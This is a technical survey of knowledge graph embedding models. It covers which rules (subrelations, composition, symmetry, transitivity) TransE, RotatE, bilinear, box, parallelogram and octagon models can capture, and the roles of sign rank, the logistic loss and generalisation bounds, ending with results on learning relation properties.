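Many rules hold at once in a family tree. Mothers are parents, and so are fathers. A mother's mother is a grandmother, and so is a father's mother. A model may have parameter settings that satisfy each of these four rules separately but none that satisfies them all together, because the rules share relations and therefore constrain the same parameters.

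A set of rules entails another rule if that rule follows logically from the set. "Mothers are parents" and "parents are ancestors" together entail that mothers are ancestors, but not that parents are mothers. Charpenay and Schockaert (2024), in *Capturing Knowledge Graphs and Rules with Octagon Embeddings*, ask for a model in which every rule entailed by the set holds, and no others. A model that lacks an entailed rule fails to draw some valid conclusion, while an extra rule leads it to draw invalid ones. Pavlović and Sallinger (2022), in *ExpressivE*, also require a rule to hold whatever the entity vectors are, so that whether it holds depends only on the relation parameters. They allow extra rules whose premises can never be true.

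### Order and subrelations

TransE gives "mother, then father" and "father, then mother" the same total shift, so it misrepresents some ordinary families. Let the shift from mother to child be (1, 0) and the shift from father to child be (0, 1), and put Bob at (1, 1). If the model fits every fact exactly, his mother Eve is at (0, 1) and his father Frank is at (1, 0). Eve's father Adam is then at (0, 0), and so is Frank's mother Grace. Because Bob's maternal grandfather and paternal grandmother share a point, any relation that holds for one in the model also holds for the other. If each of the four facts is off by at most ε, the two grandparents are at most 4ε apart.

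RotatE also places Adam and Grace at the same point. If mother is a rotation of 30° and father a rotation of 45°, turning Bob's vector back by 75° gives the vector for both.

The product of two matrices can depend on their order. RESCAL can give each of the five people a dimension and use the truth tables of mother and father as matrices. Multiplying mother by father then gives a table with a single 1, for Grace and Bob, while multiplying father by mother gives a single 1 for Adam and Bob. RESCAL can therefore represent both composed relations, although a matching product does not by itself guarantee that the conclusion follows.

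Subrelations cause a second difficulty. Suppose mother must imply parent. In an exactly fitted TransE model, Alice + m = Eve must then guarantee Alice + p = Eve, which is possible only if the relation vectors m and p are equal. But then parent also implies mother. The same rule for fathers gives f = p, so mothers, fathers and parents all become one relation. RotatE has the same problem because its relations' angles must match.

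The grandmother rules have the same problem. "A mother's mother is a grandmother" requires g = 2m, and "a father's mother is a grandmother" requires g = m + f, so m = f. Abboud and colleagues state that, in general, two compositions that share a conclusion and one premise force their other premises to be equal. They also give a RotatE example that combines symmetry and composition, in which "cousin" and "relative" are symmetric and a cousin's child is a relative. The angles of the two symmetric relations are all 0° or 180°, so the angles of "has child" must be too. That makes "has child" symmetric, so every child becomes a parent of its own parents.

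Pavlović and Sallinger trace these failures to treating relations as functions. If each relation is a function from subject to object, composing two of them completely defines the third. But the grandmother rule only places certain pairs in the grandmother relation, and a model must leave room for others.

### Giving relations some width

One way to let a model hold more rules together is to represent each relation as a region instead of an exact movement. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018), in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?*, apply this to any scoring function. They join the subject's and object's vectors end to end, so that each pair of entities is a single point, and a relation is the set of points that score above its threshold. A subrelation's region lies inside the region of the broader relation. A composition rule holds if every pair (a, c) that some b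 could connect lies in the conclusion's region. The rule must hold for all points in the space, including those with no entity yet, because somebody may add one there later.

Width cures the subrelation problem. In one dimension, let each relation allow a range of shifts:

- mother: 0.9 to 1.1
- father: 1.4 to 1.6
- parent: 0.9 to 1.6
- grandmother: 1.8 to 2.7

The ranges for mother and father now both lie inside the range for parent without being equal. Two mother-shifts add up to 1.8 to 2.2, and mother then father gives 2.3 to 2.7, so both grandmother rules hold too. But father then mother also gives 2.3 to 2.7, so the model still implies that Adam is Bob's grandmother. Charpenay and Schockaert show that such ranges can satisfy any rule made of a chain of premises, but the rule then also holds with the premises in any other order. Subrelations are therefore forced to be equal only when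 TransE is read as an exact fit, whereas order makes no difference even when that reading is relaxed.

Translations with width also cannot satisfy some other sets of rules. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert give three rules: whoever a wife is married to is a husband, every wife has a husband married to her, and nobody is both a wife and a husband. They assume that husbands occupy a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose a wife is at q and her husband is at q − r. The shift r is then allowed for marriage, so she would also be married to anyone at q + r, who would be a husband by the first rule. She is halfway between two husbands, so by convexity she is also a husband, which breaks the third rule.

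### Bilinear models and nested subrelations

RESCAL, DistMult and ComplEx are called bilinear because their scores are proportional to each entity vector. Doubling the subject's vector doubles the score, and making the vector long enough raises any positive score past any threshold. If mother implies parent for all vectors, parent's score therefore cannot be negative where mother's is positive. From this, Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert prove that mother's matrix must be a multiple of parent's, leaving aside relations that are always or never true.

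Suppose that mother's matrix is half of parent's, father's is a quarter of parent's, and all thresholds are 1. A pair then counts as mother when its parent score is at least 2, and as father when that score is at least 4, so every father is also a mother. Other multiples can reverse the order, but one of the two relations always contains the other. A bilinear model can therefore hold "mothers are parents" alone, but it can't add "fathers are parents" without also implying that all fathers are mothers or that all mothers are fathers.

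The theorem depends on requiring the rules to hold for all vectors. Suppose instead that DistMult's entity vectors have no negative components, and that parent is (1, 1), mother (1, 0) and father (0, 1), with thresholds of 0.5. Parent's score is the sum of the other two, neither of which can be negative, so both subrelation rules hold. Neither mother nor father implies the other, since two entities at (1, 0) satisfy only mother and two at (0, 1) satisfy only father. The theorem therefore shows that relation parameters alone cannot guarantee the rules, not that a trained bilinear model must confuse mothers with fathers.

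Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert also prove that, for any finite set of facts that obeys "quasi-chained" rules, a model with arbitrary convex regions can represent exactly those facts and satisfy the rules everywhere. A rule is quasi-chained if each premise shares at most one variable with the premises before it, as in the grandmother rule. However, the construction uses one dimension per entity and describes each relation as the smallest convex region around its known facts. This takes about as much storage as writing out the table, and they prove that some cases need nearly as many dimensions as there are entities.

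Outside this class, convexity can stop a model from satisfying all the rules at once. For example, nobody is their own sibling, so "is the same person as" and "is a sibling of" should never hold of the same pair. If a newcomer is halfway between Bob and his sister Carol, the pair (newcomer, newcomer) is halfway between (Bob, Bob) and (Carol, Carol), and also halfway between (Bob, Carol) and (Carol, Bob). By convexity, the newcomer is then correctly the same person as itself, but also its own sibling.

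### Boxes

BoxE (Abboud et al.) gives every entity a position and a "bump", a second vector that shifts the other entity in a fact. Each relation has two boxes. A fact r(a,b) is true if a's position plus b's bump is in the first box and b's position plus a's bump is in the second. Putting mother's boxes inside parent's makes mother a subrelation of parent, and father's boxes can go elsewhere inside parent's. A relation is symmetric if its two boxes are equal, and swapping a relation's two boxes gives its inverse.

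The model cannot capture even one composition rule, such as the rule that a mother's mother is a grandmother. If mother(Alice, Eve) and mother(Eve, Bob) are true, we can add t to the positions of Alice and Bob and subtract t from Eve's bump without changing any of the four sums in these premises. But the sum of Alice's position and Bob's bump moves by t. A large enough t puts it outside any finite box for grandmother, so grandmother(Alice, Bob) can be false while both premises are true.

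Abboud and colleagues claim that BoxE can capture any consistent finite set of rules of the other main kinds: symmetry, antisymmetry, inversion, subrelations, intersections (r₁ and r₂ together imply r₃ for the same pair) and mutual exclusion. Charpenay and Schockaert prove this false. They trace the error to Helly's theorem, which limits how convex regions can overlap. For boxes, it means that if every two of three boxes overlap, all three share a point. Suppose r₁ and r₂ together imply s, and s excludes r₃. These rules allow r₁ and r₂ to hold for one pair of people, r₁ and r₃ for another, and r₂ and r₃ for a third. If BoxE represents all those facts, every two of the three relations overlap, so all three share a point. At that point s and r₃ are both true, which violates the exclusion rule.

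Their theorem covers every model that compares entities one coordinate at a time through convex regions, including the two below. Rules that forbid something cause the difficulty. BoxE can enforce any finite set of symmetry, inversion, subrelation and intersection rules.

### Parallelograms and octagons

ExpressivE, Pavlović and Sallinger's model, restores composition by going back to one vector per entity. In each dimension, the subject's component x and the object's component y give a point (x, y) in a plane. The relation is a parallelogram in that plane, and a fact is true if its point lies inside the parallelogram in every dimension. The slopes of the sides can vary, so the order in which relations are composed matters. For example, suppose mother is a thin parallelogram around the line y = 2x and father is one around y = x + 1. Mother then father leads from x to 2x + 1, while father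 then mother leads to 2x + 2.

Pavlović and Sallinger prove that ExpressivE can capture each of the main kinds of rule, including composition where the conclusion's relation also holds for pairs the rule doesn't produce. They also prove that it can capture a chain of two compositions, where the conclusion of one is a premise of the next. They don't establish which larger sets of compositions it can capture. Larger sets are difficult because the pairs linked by two parallelograms form a convex region that need not be a parallelogram. The conclusion's parallelogram has to enclose this region, so it may include pairs that the rules don't support.

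Charpenay and Schockaert chose octagons to avoid this. Their regions set lower and upper limits on x, y, y − x and x + y, so all sides are horizontal, vertical or at 45°. Composing two octagons gives another octagon, as does intersecting them. Order can matter here too, because limits on x + y allow reflections: if mother is y = −x and father is y = x + 1 in some dimension, the two orders lead to −x + 1 and −x − 1. (The reflection is symmetric, so another dimension has to keep mother from being so.)

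Octagon embeddings can represent any set of facts. They can also capture any set of symmetry, inversion, subrelation and intersection rules with no unwanted rule of the kinds considered. For compositions the result is narrower. It requires that no relation occur twice in a rule, either in the given rules or in the non-trivial chain rules that they entail. The mother's-mother rule falls outside it at once. And a pair of very ordinary rules is provably too much:

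- a parent's parent is a grandparent
- a grandparent's grandparent is a great-great-grandparent

Every octagon embedding that satisfies both also satisfies some composition rule that does not follow from them. The positive result also leaves out inverse relations, which are needed for inferences such as "teammates play the same sport". Charpenay and Schockaert suspect that comparing different coordinates of the two entities would fix this.

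### Reshuffled coordinates

*Faithful Differentiable Reasoning with Reshuffled Region-based Embeddings* (Pavlovic, Sallinger and Schockaert, 2025) represents each relation as a list of ordering constraints. Each constraint requires one component of the subject's embedding to be no greater than a component of the object's, possibly in a different position. Suppose mother(x, y) requires x₁ ≤ y₂ and father(y, z) requires y₂ ≤ z₃. Mother then father gives x₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ z₃, so x₁ ≤ z₃ can represent "paternal grandmother". Father then mother gives x₂ ≤ y₃ and y₁ ≤ z₂, which share no component of y, so nothing follows about x and z.

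The components act as a finite memory of the path so far, and the results match those for finite automata. The model can exactly capture sets of "left-regular" rules, in which only the first premise may be a relation that appears in a rule's conclusion. An example is "an ancestor of someone's parent is an ancestor of that person" (ancestor(x,y) ∧ parent(y,z) ⇒ ancestor(x,z)). The construction fails for rule sets that require unlimited counting, such as matching any number of steps up a family tree with the same number of steps down. For arbitrary chain rules, it works up to any fixed number of inference steps. This covers the parent and grandparent pair that octagons cannot capture, which never takes more than three steps.

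These theorems concern closed path rules, whose premises form one chain from subject to object. *Project Auto-World* (2026) points out that other rules matter too, and that methods that follow single paths are insufficient for them. An intersection rule, for example, needs two facts side by side rather than in a chain. In a 2026 keynote, Schockaert still listed among the disadvantages of knowledge graph embeddings that it is unclear what kinds of reasoning different models can do.

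### Do the limits matter after training?

These results concern parameters that could be chosen, but gradient descent may not find them. The usual argument for their relevance to learning is that a model cannot learn rules it cannot capture. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert argue this for subrelations, and *Differentiable Reasoning about Knowledge Graphs with Region-based Graph Neural Networks* (2024), the first version of the reshuffled model's paper, calls capture a necessary condition for learning rules. The argument is right about rules that hold for every point in the space. But link prediction only requires good rankings among existing entities, and the DistMult example with non-negative vectors shows that these rankings can satisfy rules that the relation parameters don't enforce.

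In at least one case, an impossibility proof predicted what happened in training. Without limits on x + y, a region that contains (a, b) and (b, a) must also contain (a, a), because a range of shifts that includes d and −d includes 0. So a model without those limits can't represent a symmetric relation that no entity has to itself. On WN18RR, where symmetry is common, Charpenay and Schockaert's model without the limits ranked the correct answer first in 1.8% of queries. Adding the limits, with no other change to the scoring, raised this to 39.6%. As predicted, the weaker models ranked the query entity itself first for most relations.

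Composition is less clear. Pavlović and Sallinger used rules that the miner AMIE had found in WN18RR and collected the test facts that each rule derives from the training data. They expected RotatE to do well only on relations that are the conclusion of at most one composition rule, and ExpressivE to do well on the others too. The MRRs were:

| Conclusion | Rule | ExpressivE | RotatE | BoxE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
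| verb group | symmetry | 1.000 | 0.865 | 0.906 |
| verb group | three compositions | 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.801–0.806 |
| also see | symmetry | 0.985 | 0.975 | 0.727 |
| also see | composition with itself | 0.818 | 0.771 | 0.632 |
| also see | composition with its inverse | 0.907 | 0.893 | 0.645 |
| topic domain | composition | 0.621 | 0.599 | 0.547 |

ExpressivE leads RotatE on "verb group", as expected, and the gap is small on "topic domain", which has only one rule. But RotatE is also close behind on "also see", which has several rules. BoxE beats RotatE on the "verb group" compositions even though it cannot capture composition. RotatE also trails on the symmetry of "verb group", although it can capture symmetry. Something besides the ability to capture composition must therefore affect the scores. Since the same test fact can follow from several rules, symmetry may account for part of the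 composition scores. The experiment also does not test for unwanted rules, because it selects only true conclusions.

Benchmark scores are also only loosely related to which rules a model can hold. Abboud and colleagues report an MRR of 0.337 for BoxE on FB15k-237, which contains several compositions, against 0.338 for RotatE. RotatE makes any composition of two symmetric relations symmetric, and they think this defect helps it on WN18RR, where 4 of the 11 relations are symmetric. When Pavlović and Sallinger set the widths in ExpressivE to zero, which removes its ability to hold subrelations, its MRR fell from 0.508 to 0.482 on WN18RR but rose from 0.333 to 0.350 on FB15k-237. They suggest that the extra parameters make training more likely to stop at a poor solution. In Charpenay and Schockaert's comparison, giving TransE an explicit width, which lets it hold subrelations, left its MRR on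 FB15k-237 at 0.332.

An experiment by Abboud and colleagues more directly tests the opposite inference, that a model learns the rules it can hold. They trained BoxE on 90% of SportsNELL, a graph of sports facts with a known set of rules that BoxE can hold. They trained it once on the facts alone and once with the rules built into the boxes. The test set included conclusions that follow from the training facts by those rules. BoxE ranked the correct entity among its top ten answers 99.7% of the time with the rules built in and 78.0% without them. If training on the facts alone had fully taught BoxE the rules, building them in would have added little.

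## Why low rank and a logistic loss favour regular relations

BoxE ranked most of the held-out SportsNELL facts correctly without built-in rules, so a model can partly learn to follow rules from facts alone. A model that can represent a rule could usually also break it and still fit the training facts, so something besides this capacity must favour parameter values that predict the missing facts correctly. For low-rank models, the usual explanation is that they have few parameters and can fit many facts only if those facts share some pattern.

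One relation over 1,000 people has a table of a million cells, which can be filled in 2^1,000,000 ways. At rank 3, CP describes the table with 6,000 numbers, three for each person as subject and three as object (a single relation's own weights add no further freedom). Nickel and Tresp (2013), in *An Analysis of Tensor Models for Learning on Structured Data*, use a theorem that m polynomials of degree d in q variables can produce at most (4edm/q)^q patterns of signs. Each cell's score is a polynomial of degree 2 in the 6,000 numbers, so CP can produce at most about 2^71,000 tables, or one in 2^929,000 of those possible. If one of these tables fits half a million known cells, coincidence is a poor explanation, and the table's values for the other half million are some evidence of the true ones.

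### Rank and sign rank

This explanation seems to fail for some of the simplest relations. In *Reducing the Rank of Relational Factorization Models by Including Observable Patterns*, Nickel, Jiang and Tresp prove that a factorisation needs at least m components to reproduce a table of m marriages exactly. A thousand couples would need at least a thousand components, although one symmetry rule predicts half of the facts from the other half. They conclude that factorisation is poorly suited to such relations, and add a term to RESCAL for the predictions of rules and similar methods.

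Orderings can also have high rank. If people are sorted from oldest to youngest, the 0/1 table for "born no later than" has 1s on and above the diagonal and 0s below, so its rank equals the number of people, the highest possible. Yet *On Approximate Reasoning Capabilities of Low-Rank Vector Spaces* (Bouchard, Singh and Trouillon, 2015) found that models with very few dimensions easily learn orderings and one-to-one relations.

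Their explanation is that, instead of reproducing the 0s and 1s, a model only has to put true facts above a threshold and false facts below it. The sign rank of a table is the smallest rank of any real matrix that does this. Nickel and his co-authors had also considered sign rank, but set it aside because no practical algorithm computes it.

For an ordering, the sign rank is 1. Number the entities by position, give entity i the value 2^(−i) as a subject, and give entity j the value 2^j as an object. The product is 2^(j−i), which is at least 1 exactly when j is at least i:

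| Subject | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Every row is a multiple of the first, so the matrix has rank 1, however many entities there are. The construction uses separate subject and object values for each entity, which CP has and DistMult lacks. A single complex component is enough for ComplEx. If each person's embedding is x + i, where x is their age, and the relation's embedding is i, the score is the subject's age minus the object's.

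Equality, the relation that each entity has only to itself, needs only two dimensions. If the entities are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the dot product of two entities is the cosine of the angle between them. With 20 entities, each scores 1 with itself and at most 0.951 with any other, so a threshold of 0.98 separates the two cases. Two dimensions are also enough to represent marriage among a thousand couples in much the same way, even in DistMult. If spouses are on opposite sides of the circle and both relation weights are −1, each person scores 1 with their spouse, less than 1 with everyone else and −1 with themselves.

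Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sign rank versus VC dimension*, define sign rank without a threshold, so true cells must be positive and false cells negative. Equality has sign rank 3 under this definition. The ranks given by the two definitions differ by at most one, because one extra component can replace the threshold.

They also describe a construction that covers many more relations. If the objects stand in a fixed order and each subject's true objects form one unbroken run from position a to position b, the expression −(j − a + ½)(j − b − ½) is positive for positions j in the run and negative elsewhere. It expands to a weighted sum of j², j and 1, so three components are enough. If each subject has at most D true objects, scattered anywhere in the order, a polynomial of degree 2D can separate them from the other objects, using 2D + 1 components.

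### What the loss rewards

The loss determines whether ordinary rank or sign rank matters. The squared loss adds up the squared differences between scores and their targets. In the ordering above, the top right cell has a score of 8 and a target of 1, so it adds 49 to the loss even though it is on the correct side of the threshold. Minimising this loss means finding a low-rank matrix close in value to the 0s and 1s, which is impossible for a table like equality. With 20 entities, predicting 0 everywhere gives a loss of 20, and the best matrix of rank 3 still gives 17.

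The logistic loss keeps falling as a score moves further onto the correct side. A score of 8 with a threshold of 1 gives a loss of about 0.001. *Logistic Tensor Factorization for Multi-Relational Data* (2013) had already adapted RESCAL to true-or-false data, and Bouchard and his co-authors gave a reason why this should help.

However, a model that uses only as many dimensions as the sign rank requires needs long vectors. With 1,000 entities on the circle, neighbouring unit vectors have a dot product of 0.99998. To give true facts a probability of 88% and neighbouring false ones 12%, the vectors need a length of about 450, which regularisation penalises heavily. In 100 dimensions, 1,000 random unit vectors typically all have pairwise dot products below 0.5, and a length of less than 3 is enough for the same probabilities. A regularised model therefore does better with more dimensions than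 the sign rank requires. This fits the finding by Bouchard and colleagues that the rank needed in practice seemed to grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of entities.

### Orderings, sequences and countries

Their test on equality hid no cells, so it shows how well a trained model can reproduce known entries, not whether it can predict missing ones. Stochastic gradient descent with the logistic loss reconstructed the table accurately at a rank of about 3 or less, almost regardless of the table's size, while the squared loss needed a far higher rank.

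To test orderings, they made five families of four members each. The relation followed the order of members within a family and never held between families. They removed 10% of the relations, all from the last two families, and trained rank-3 models on the rest. The logistic model filled in the missing facts, but the squared-loss model did not. They show this with a picture of the predicted table and report no score. They give the formula for DistMult, which cannot represent an ordering, but they also describe the model as equivalent to CP, so they presumably trained separate subject and object vectors.

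The sequence data linked each item to the next one and the one after that. The logistic model again recovered missing facts at rank 3. The squared-loss model did not, and some of its predictions fell outside the range from 0 to 1. In both datasets, each subject's true objects form an unbroken run, so three components can represent them.

The third dataset, Countries, contains 245 countries, 22 subcontinents and four continents (Europe and Asia count as one). Its relations are isInside and isNeighbor, the latter for land borders. Bouchard and his co-authors held out facts about one continent at a time and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted facts that are true) and recall (the share of true facts that the model predicts). The results, in percent, were:

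| Loss | Rank | isInside | isNeighbor | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Squared | 10 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 42.9 |
| Squared | 20 | 0.0 | 72.3 | 50.0 |
| Logistic | 5 | 88.9 | 50.0 | 70.6 |
| Logistic | 10 | 100.0 | 83.3 | 90.9 |

The logistic loss clearly scored higher, but the test was probably tiny. The paper does not give its size, but every score except what looks like a misprint (72.3 for 72.7) fits a test with five true isInside facts and five or six true isNeighbor facts. If so, the rank-10 models differ by four correct isInside facts and three correct isNeighbor facts.

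It is also unclear which facts the models could reason from. If France is in Western Europe and Western Europe is in Europe, transitivity puts France in Europe. But according to the paper, all relations between two entities of the held-out continent were unknown in training, which would remove both premises. A model could still place France in Europe by elimination, since the training data include the fact that it is not in any other continent. But borders within the held-out continent would be almost impossible to predict, so a score of 83.3 suggests that the training set contained more than the paper describes.

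### Does filling the gaps show transitivity?

Bouchard and his co-authors argue that a model which correctly fills in the missing cells of an ordering is "able to perform transitivity reasoning". This inference is doubtful, partly because the same rank-3 model also filled in the missing cells of "next or next but one" in the sequence data. That relation is not transitive, since it links item 1 to item 3 and item 3 to item 5, but not item 1 to item 5. The inference matters beyond this one experiment because Trouillon and colleagues later found that most of their models learned transitive relations almost perfectly at very low rank.

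At rank 1, the algebra shows what the model uses instead. Each score is a subject value times an object value, so for any entities a, b and c (provided that b's score with itself is not 0):

score(a, c) = score(a, b) · score(b, c) / score(b, b)

This equation looks like transitivity because the premises are on the right. The conclusion follows if scores are positive, the threshold is 1 and b does not have the relation to itself. But if score(b, b) is 2, premises with scores of 1 and 1.2 give the conclusion a score of 0.6, which is below the threshold. The equation also holds for cells that are not premises, because any three corners of a rectangle in the table determine the fourth, so score(a, c) equals score(a, d) · score(e, c) / score(e, d) for any other d and e. In a well-filled table, many rectangles contain the missing cell, and the one built from the premises has no special role.

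For CP, a simple change to the data makes this plain. Take the ordering of A, B and C, with rows for subjects, and rename the columns from A, B, C to C, A, B:

| Subject | C | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | true |
| B | false | true | true |
| C | false | false | true |

Now r(C, B) and r(B, A) are true but r(C, A) is false, so the relation is no longer transitive. CP has separate vectors for subjects and objects, so renaming the columns only renames the object vectors. Training is otherwise the same, and the model recovers hidden cells equally well, so its success on the original ordering cannot be evidence that it learned transitivity.

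The argument does not apply to ComplEx or RESCAL, which use the same vector for an entity in both roles, but low rank does not force transitivity on them either. *A Theory of Tournament Representations* (Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir, 2021) studies tournaments, in which every two players meet and one wins. It considers scores that change sign when the players are swapped, as in ComplEx with an imaginary relation. One complex component can represent any ranking of the players, as in the example with ages. It can also represent a cycle. If A, B and C are at 0°, 120° and 240° on a circle, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same score.

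Rajkumar and his co-authors prove that, even at this rank, the players whom any one player beats must form a ranking without cycles, and so must those who beat that player. For example, no player can beat all three members of a cycle. Low rank therefore excludes many intransitive tournaments, but not all.

A table can have low sign rank and still have missing facts that are impossible to predict. Suppose that 1,000 people each pick two others at random. The table of picks has two true objects per subject, so its sign rank is at most 5 by the polynomial construction. But if one pick is missing, the other picks give no information about who it was. A five-component model can fit the visible cells equally well with the right person or a wrong one in the gap. In an ordering, the visible cells constrain the missing ones much more. Prediction depends on whether the low-rank tables that fit the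 known cells agree about the missing ones.

### When there is plenty of room

Real models may have enough dimensions. Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, analyse every model whose last step is a dot product with the object's vector, including DistMult, ComplEx and RESCAL. They arrange the whole graph as one table with a row for each pair of subject and relation. To give every score the right sign, a model needs at least as many dimensions as the table's sign rank. Ranking all correct answers above all wrong ones can take one dimension fewer. The number of dimensions needed to give all correct answers one score and all wrong answers another depends on the table's ordinary rank, which is usually much larger than its sign rank.

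The polynomial construction gives an upper bound on the sign rank. In FB15k-237, one query has 4,364 correct answers, so 8,729 dimensions are enough, and a better ordering of the entities reduces this to 1,185. These figures apply to models that can choose a separate vector for every pair of subject and relation. It is an open question whether DistMult or ComplEx could fit the graph with so few dimensions, and whether gradient descent would find the solution.

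Raising the rank limit makes little difference on FB15k-237. The best standard model that Badreddine and colleagues trained had an MRR of 0.321 with 200 dimensions and 0.331 with 1,000. They also replaced the last step with a mixture of several dot-product predictions, which removes the rank limit. At 1,000 dimensions, this raised the average MRR by 0.002 on FB15k-237 and by 0.035 on Hetionet, a larger and denser biomedical graph.

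At 1,000 dimensions, RESCAL has 488.5 million parameters on FB15k-237, over 800 times the number of facts in the full FB15k. Limited capacity cannot explain why such a large model generalises, so something else must constrain it.

Regularisation may explain why a model with many dimensions can behave like one with few. For a single table, penalising the squared lengths of the subject and object vectors amounts to penalising the trace norm of the score matrix. The trace norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches space in different directions, and the rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. *Collaborative Filtering in a Non-Uniform World* (2010) explains that a limit on a scaled trace norm plays almost the same role as a limit on rank in guarantees about how many known cells a learner needs.

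Xiao and Cao measured this on Kinship, a graph of 104 people and 25 relations, where their regulariser reduced the combined trace norms of TuckER's predictions from 30,786 to 11,037. On WN18RR, the regulariser raised TuckER's MRR by 0.055, compared with 0.003 for the ordinary penalty on squared lengths. They reason that inverse and composed relations make rows of the fact table similar, so a penalty that favours similar rows should suit such data. The same penalty would also favour similarity from any other source, such as two people having the same nationality and profession.

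Gradient descent may also favour low rank without any penalty. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) reports experiments on low-rank tensors with hidden cells. The model had enough components to represent any tensor, so it could have matched the visible cells and filled the hidden ones with any values. But gradient descent tended to find low-rank solutions and recover the hidden values, especially when training started from very small initial values. *Implicit Regularization for Tubal Tensor Factorizations via Gradient Descent* (2024) proves a similar result for one type of factorisation. Researchers study similar tendencies in the attention layers of language models.

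These results do not transfer directly to knowledge graphs. They concern tensors of low ordinary rank, but an ordering written as 0s and 1s has full rank. The training differs too, because Trouillon and his co-authors began with random numbers of variance 1, which are not small, and used AdaGrad, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter.

### What learning theory guarantees

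Nickel and Tresp turned the count of sign patterns into the first error bounds for tensor factorisation. If a class of models can produce S sign patterns and the n known cells are a uniform random sample, then with probability 1 − δ every model in the class satisfies

error on all cells < error on known cells + √((log S − log δ) / 2n)

For CP at rank 3 with 1,000 people and half a million known cells, the square root is about 0.22, so a model that fits the known cells perfectly gets at most 22% of the whole table wrong. This bound is informative for an ordering, where half of the cells are true. It is not informative for marriage, where at most one cell in a thousand is true, so a model that calls everything false gets at most 0.1% wrong. The bound also cannot explain the experiment with five families, because with only 20 entities the formula allows about 2^740 patterns, more than the 2^400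 tables that exist.

*PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Knowledge Graph Representation Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Whang, 2024) derives bounds that depend on the size of the learned matrices, not just their number. The framework covers RESCAL, DistMult, ComplEx, TransE and RotatE, as well as models that first pass information between neighbouring entities through L layers. On three real graphs, the gap between training error and overall error grew with the size of the matrices and the number of layers, as the bounds predict, but all of these experiments used one to three layers. For the plain embedding models, L is 0, so the published formula multiplies its main term by zero. This cannot be right, and the formula needs a correction before it can be applied to them.

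A relation can also follow a strict rule and be learnable from few examples without having low rank, in which case it still needs a large embedding. In a finite projective plane, for example, any two points lie on exactly one common line. Alon and colleagues prove that the sign rank of "point lies on line" grows at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of points. Yet its VC dimension, which determines how many random examples a learner needs in principle, is always 2. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (2026) proves that a similar gap remains when sign rank is defined to tolerate some errors.

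The bounds of Nickel and Tresp and of Lee and his co-authors assume that the known facts are a random sample. Testing a rule means hiding facts selectively, for example every grandmother fact in one family but none of the mother facts, and neither bound covers that case. For CP, Nickel and Tresp's bound is also identical for an ordering and for its non-transitive version with renamed columns. It can guarantee that most predictions are right, but it cannot show whether a model uses the rule or fills in rectangles.

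## Symmetry, antisymmetry and transitivity in a single relation

A direct way to test whether a model learns a rule is to train it on facts that obey the rule by construction. Trouillon and colleagues began their 2019 study with the simplest case, a graph of 50 entities and one relation. They generated a random table with a chosen property, hid some of its cells and measured how well each model filled them in.

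The properties are symmetry, antisymmetry, transitivity, reflexivity and irreflexivity. A relation is transitive if r(a,b) and r(b,c) imply r(a,c), which is the composition of the relation with itself. It is reflexive if every entity has the relation to itself and irreflexive if no entity does, so these last two properties concern only the diagonal of the table.

### Generating the tables

The procedure starts with a table of random +1s (true) and −1s (false), except on the diagonal, which is all true, all false or blank. It then goes over the table repeatedly until a pass changes nothing. For symmetry, it copies each value r(a,b) above the diagonal to the mirror cell r(b,a) below. For antisymmetry, it gives the mirror cell the opposite value. For transitivity, it writes +1 for r(a,c) whenever r(a,b) and r(b,c) are both true for some b. Trouillon and his co-authors discarded any table in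 which the share of true facts was more than one percentage point away from half.

There are three options for the diagonal (all true, all false or unconstrained), three for mirror cells (equal, opposite or unconstrained) and two for transitivity (required or not), which makes 18 combinations. Three of them impose nothing outside the diagonal, so nobody could predict the other cells. Two more can also be excluded. If r(a,b) and r(b,a) are both true, transitivity makes r(a,a) true, which irreflexivity forbids. An irreflexive, symmetric and transitive relation therefore has no true facts, and an irreflexive and transitive relation is always antisymmetric, a case already counted. This leaves 13 combinations.

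The diagonal made almost no difference to the results, which leaves five kinds of table to compare: symmetric, antisymmetric, transitive, symmetric and transitive, and antisymmetric and transitive. For each table, the models trained on 80% of the cells, with 10% held out for validation and 10% for testing. This was repeated ten times with a different tenth as the test set, and the reported score is the mean of the ten average precisions. The rank K ranged from 5 to 50.

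### Why a perfect reasoner misses some facts

In the purely symmetric table, the value for each pair of entities is in effect a separate coin toss, so the only evidence about r(b,a) is its mirror fact, r(a,b). A random split puts both facts in the test set about 10% of the time, and then even a logic engine with the symmetry rule can only assign a probability of 0.5. The engine's average precision works out to about 0.995.

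The models have slightly less information than the engine, because they learn their embeddings from the training facts alone, while the engine also uses the validation facts. The training facts include the mirror of only 80% of the test facts, and a perfect reasoner limited to them would score about 0.98. The same figures hold for the antisymmetric table.

An earlier experiment avoided this problem. In 2016, Trouillon and colleagues trained models on one symmetric and one antisymmetric relation over 30 entities. *Knowledge Graph Completion via Complex Tensor Factorization* (2017) explains that the training set always contained one direction of every pair, so every test fact was predictable. Only ComplEx succeeded on both relations. In *Complex and Holographic Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs* (2017), Trouillon and Nickel repeated the test with 50 entities, and ComplEx reached perfect average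 precision on both relations. So did HolE, which is mathematically equivalent to ComplEx but needed twice the rank.

### Results by model

The 2019 study shows most of its scores only in plots, but the pattern is clear:

| Model | Symmetric | Antisymmetric | The three transitive tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | near perfect | near perfect | near perfect |
| RESCAL | good, behind ComplEx | second best | near perfect |
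| DistMult | good | fails | near perfect only with symmetry |
| TransE | good | poor | near perfect |
| CP | fails | fails | near perfect |
| F model | fails | fails | fails |

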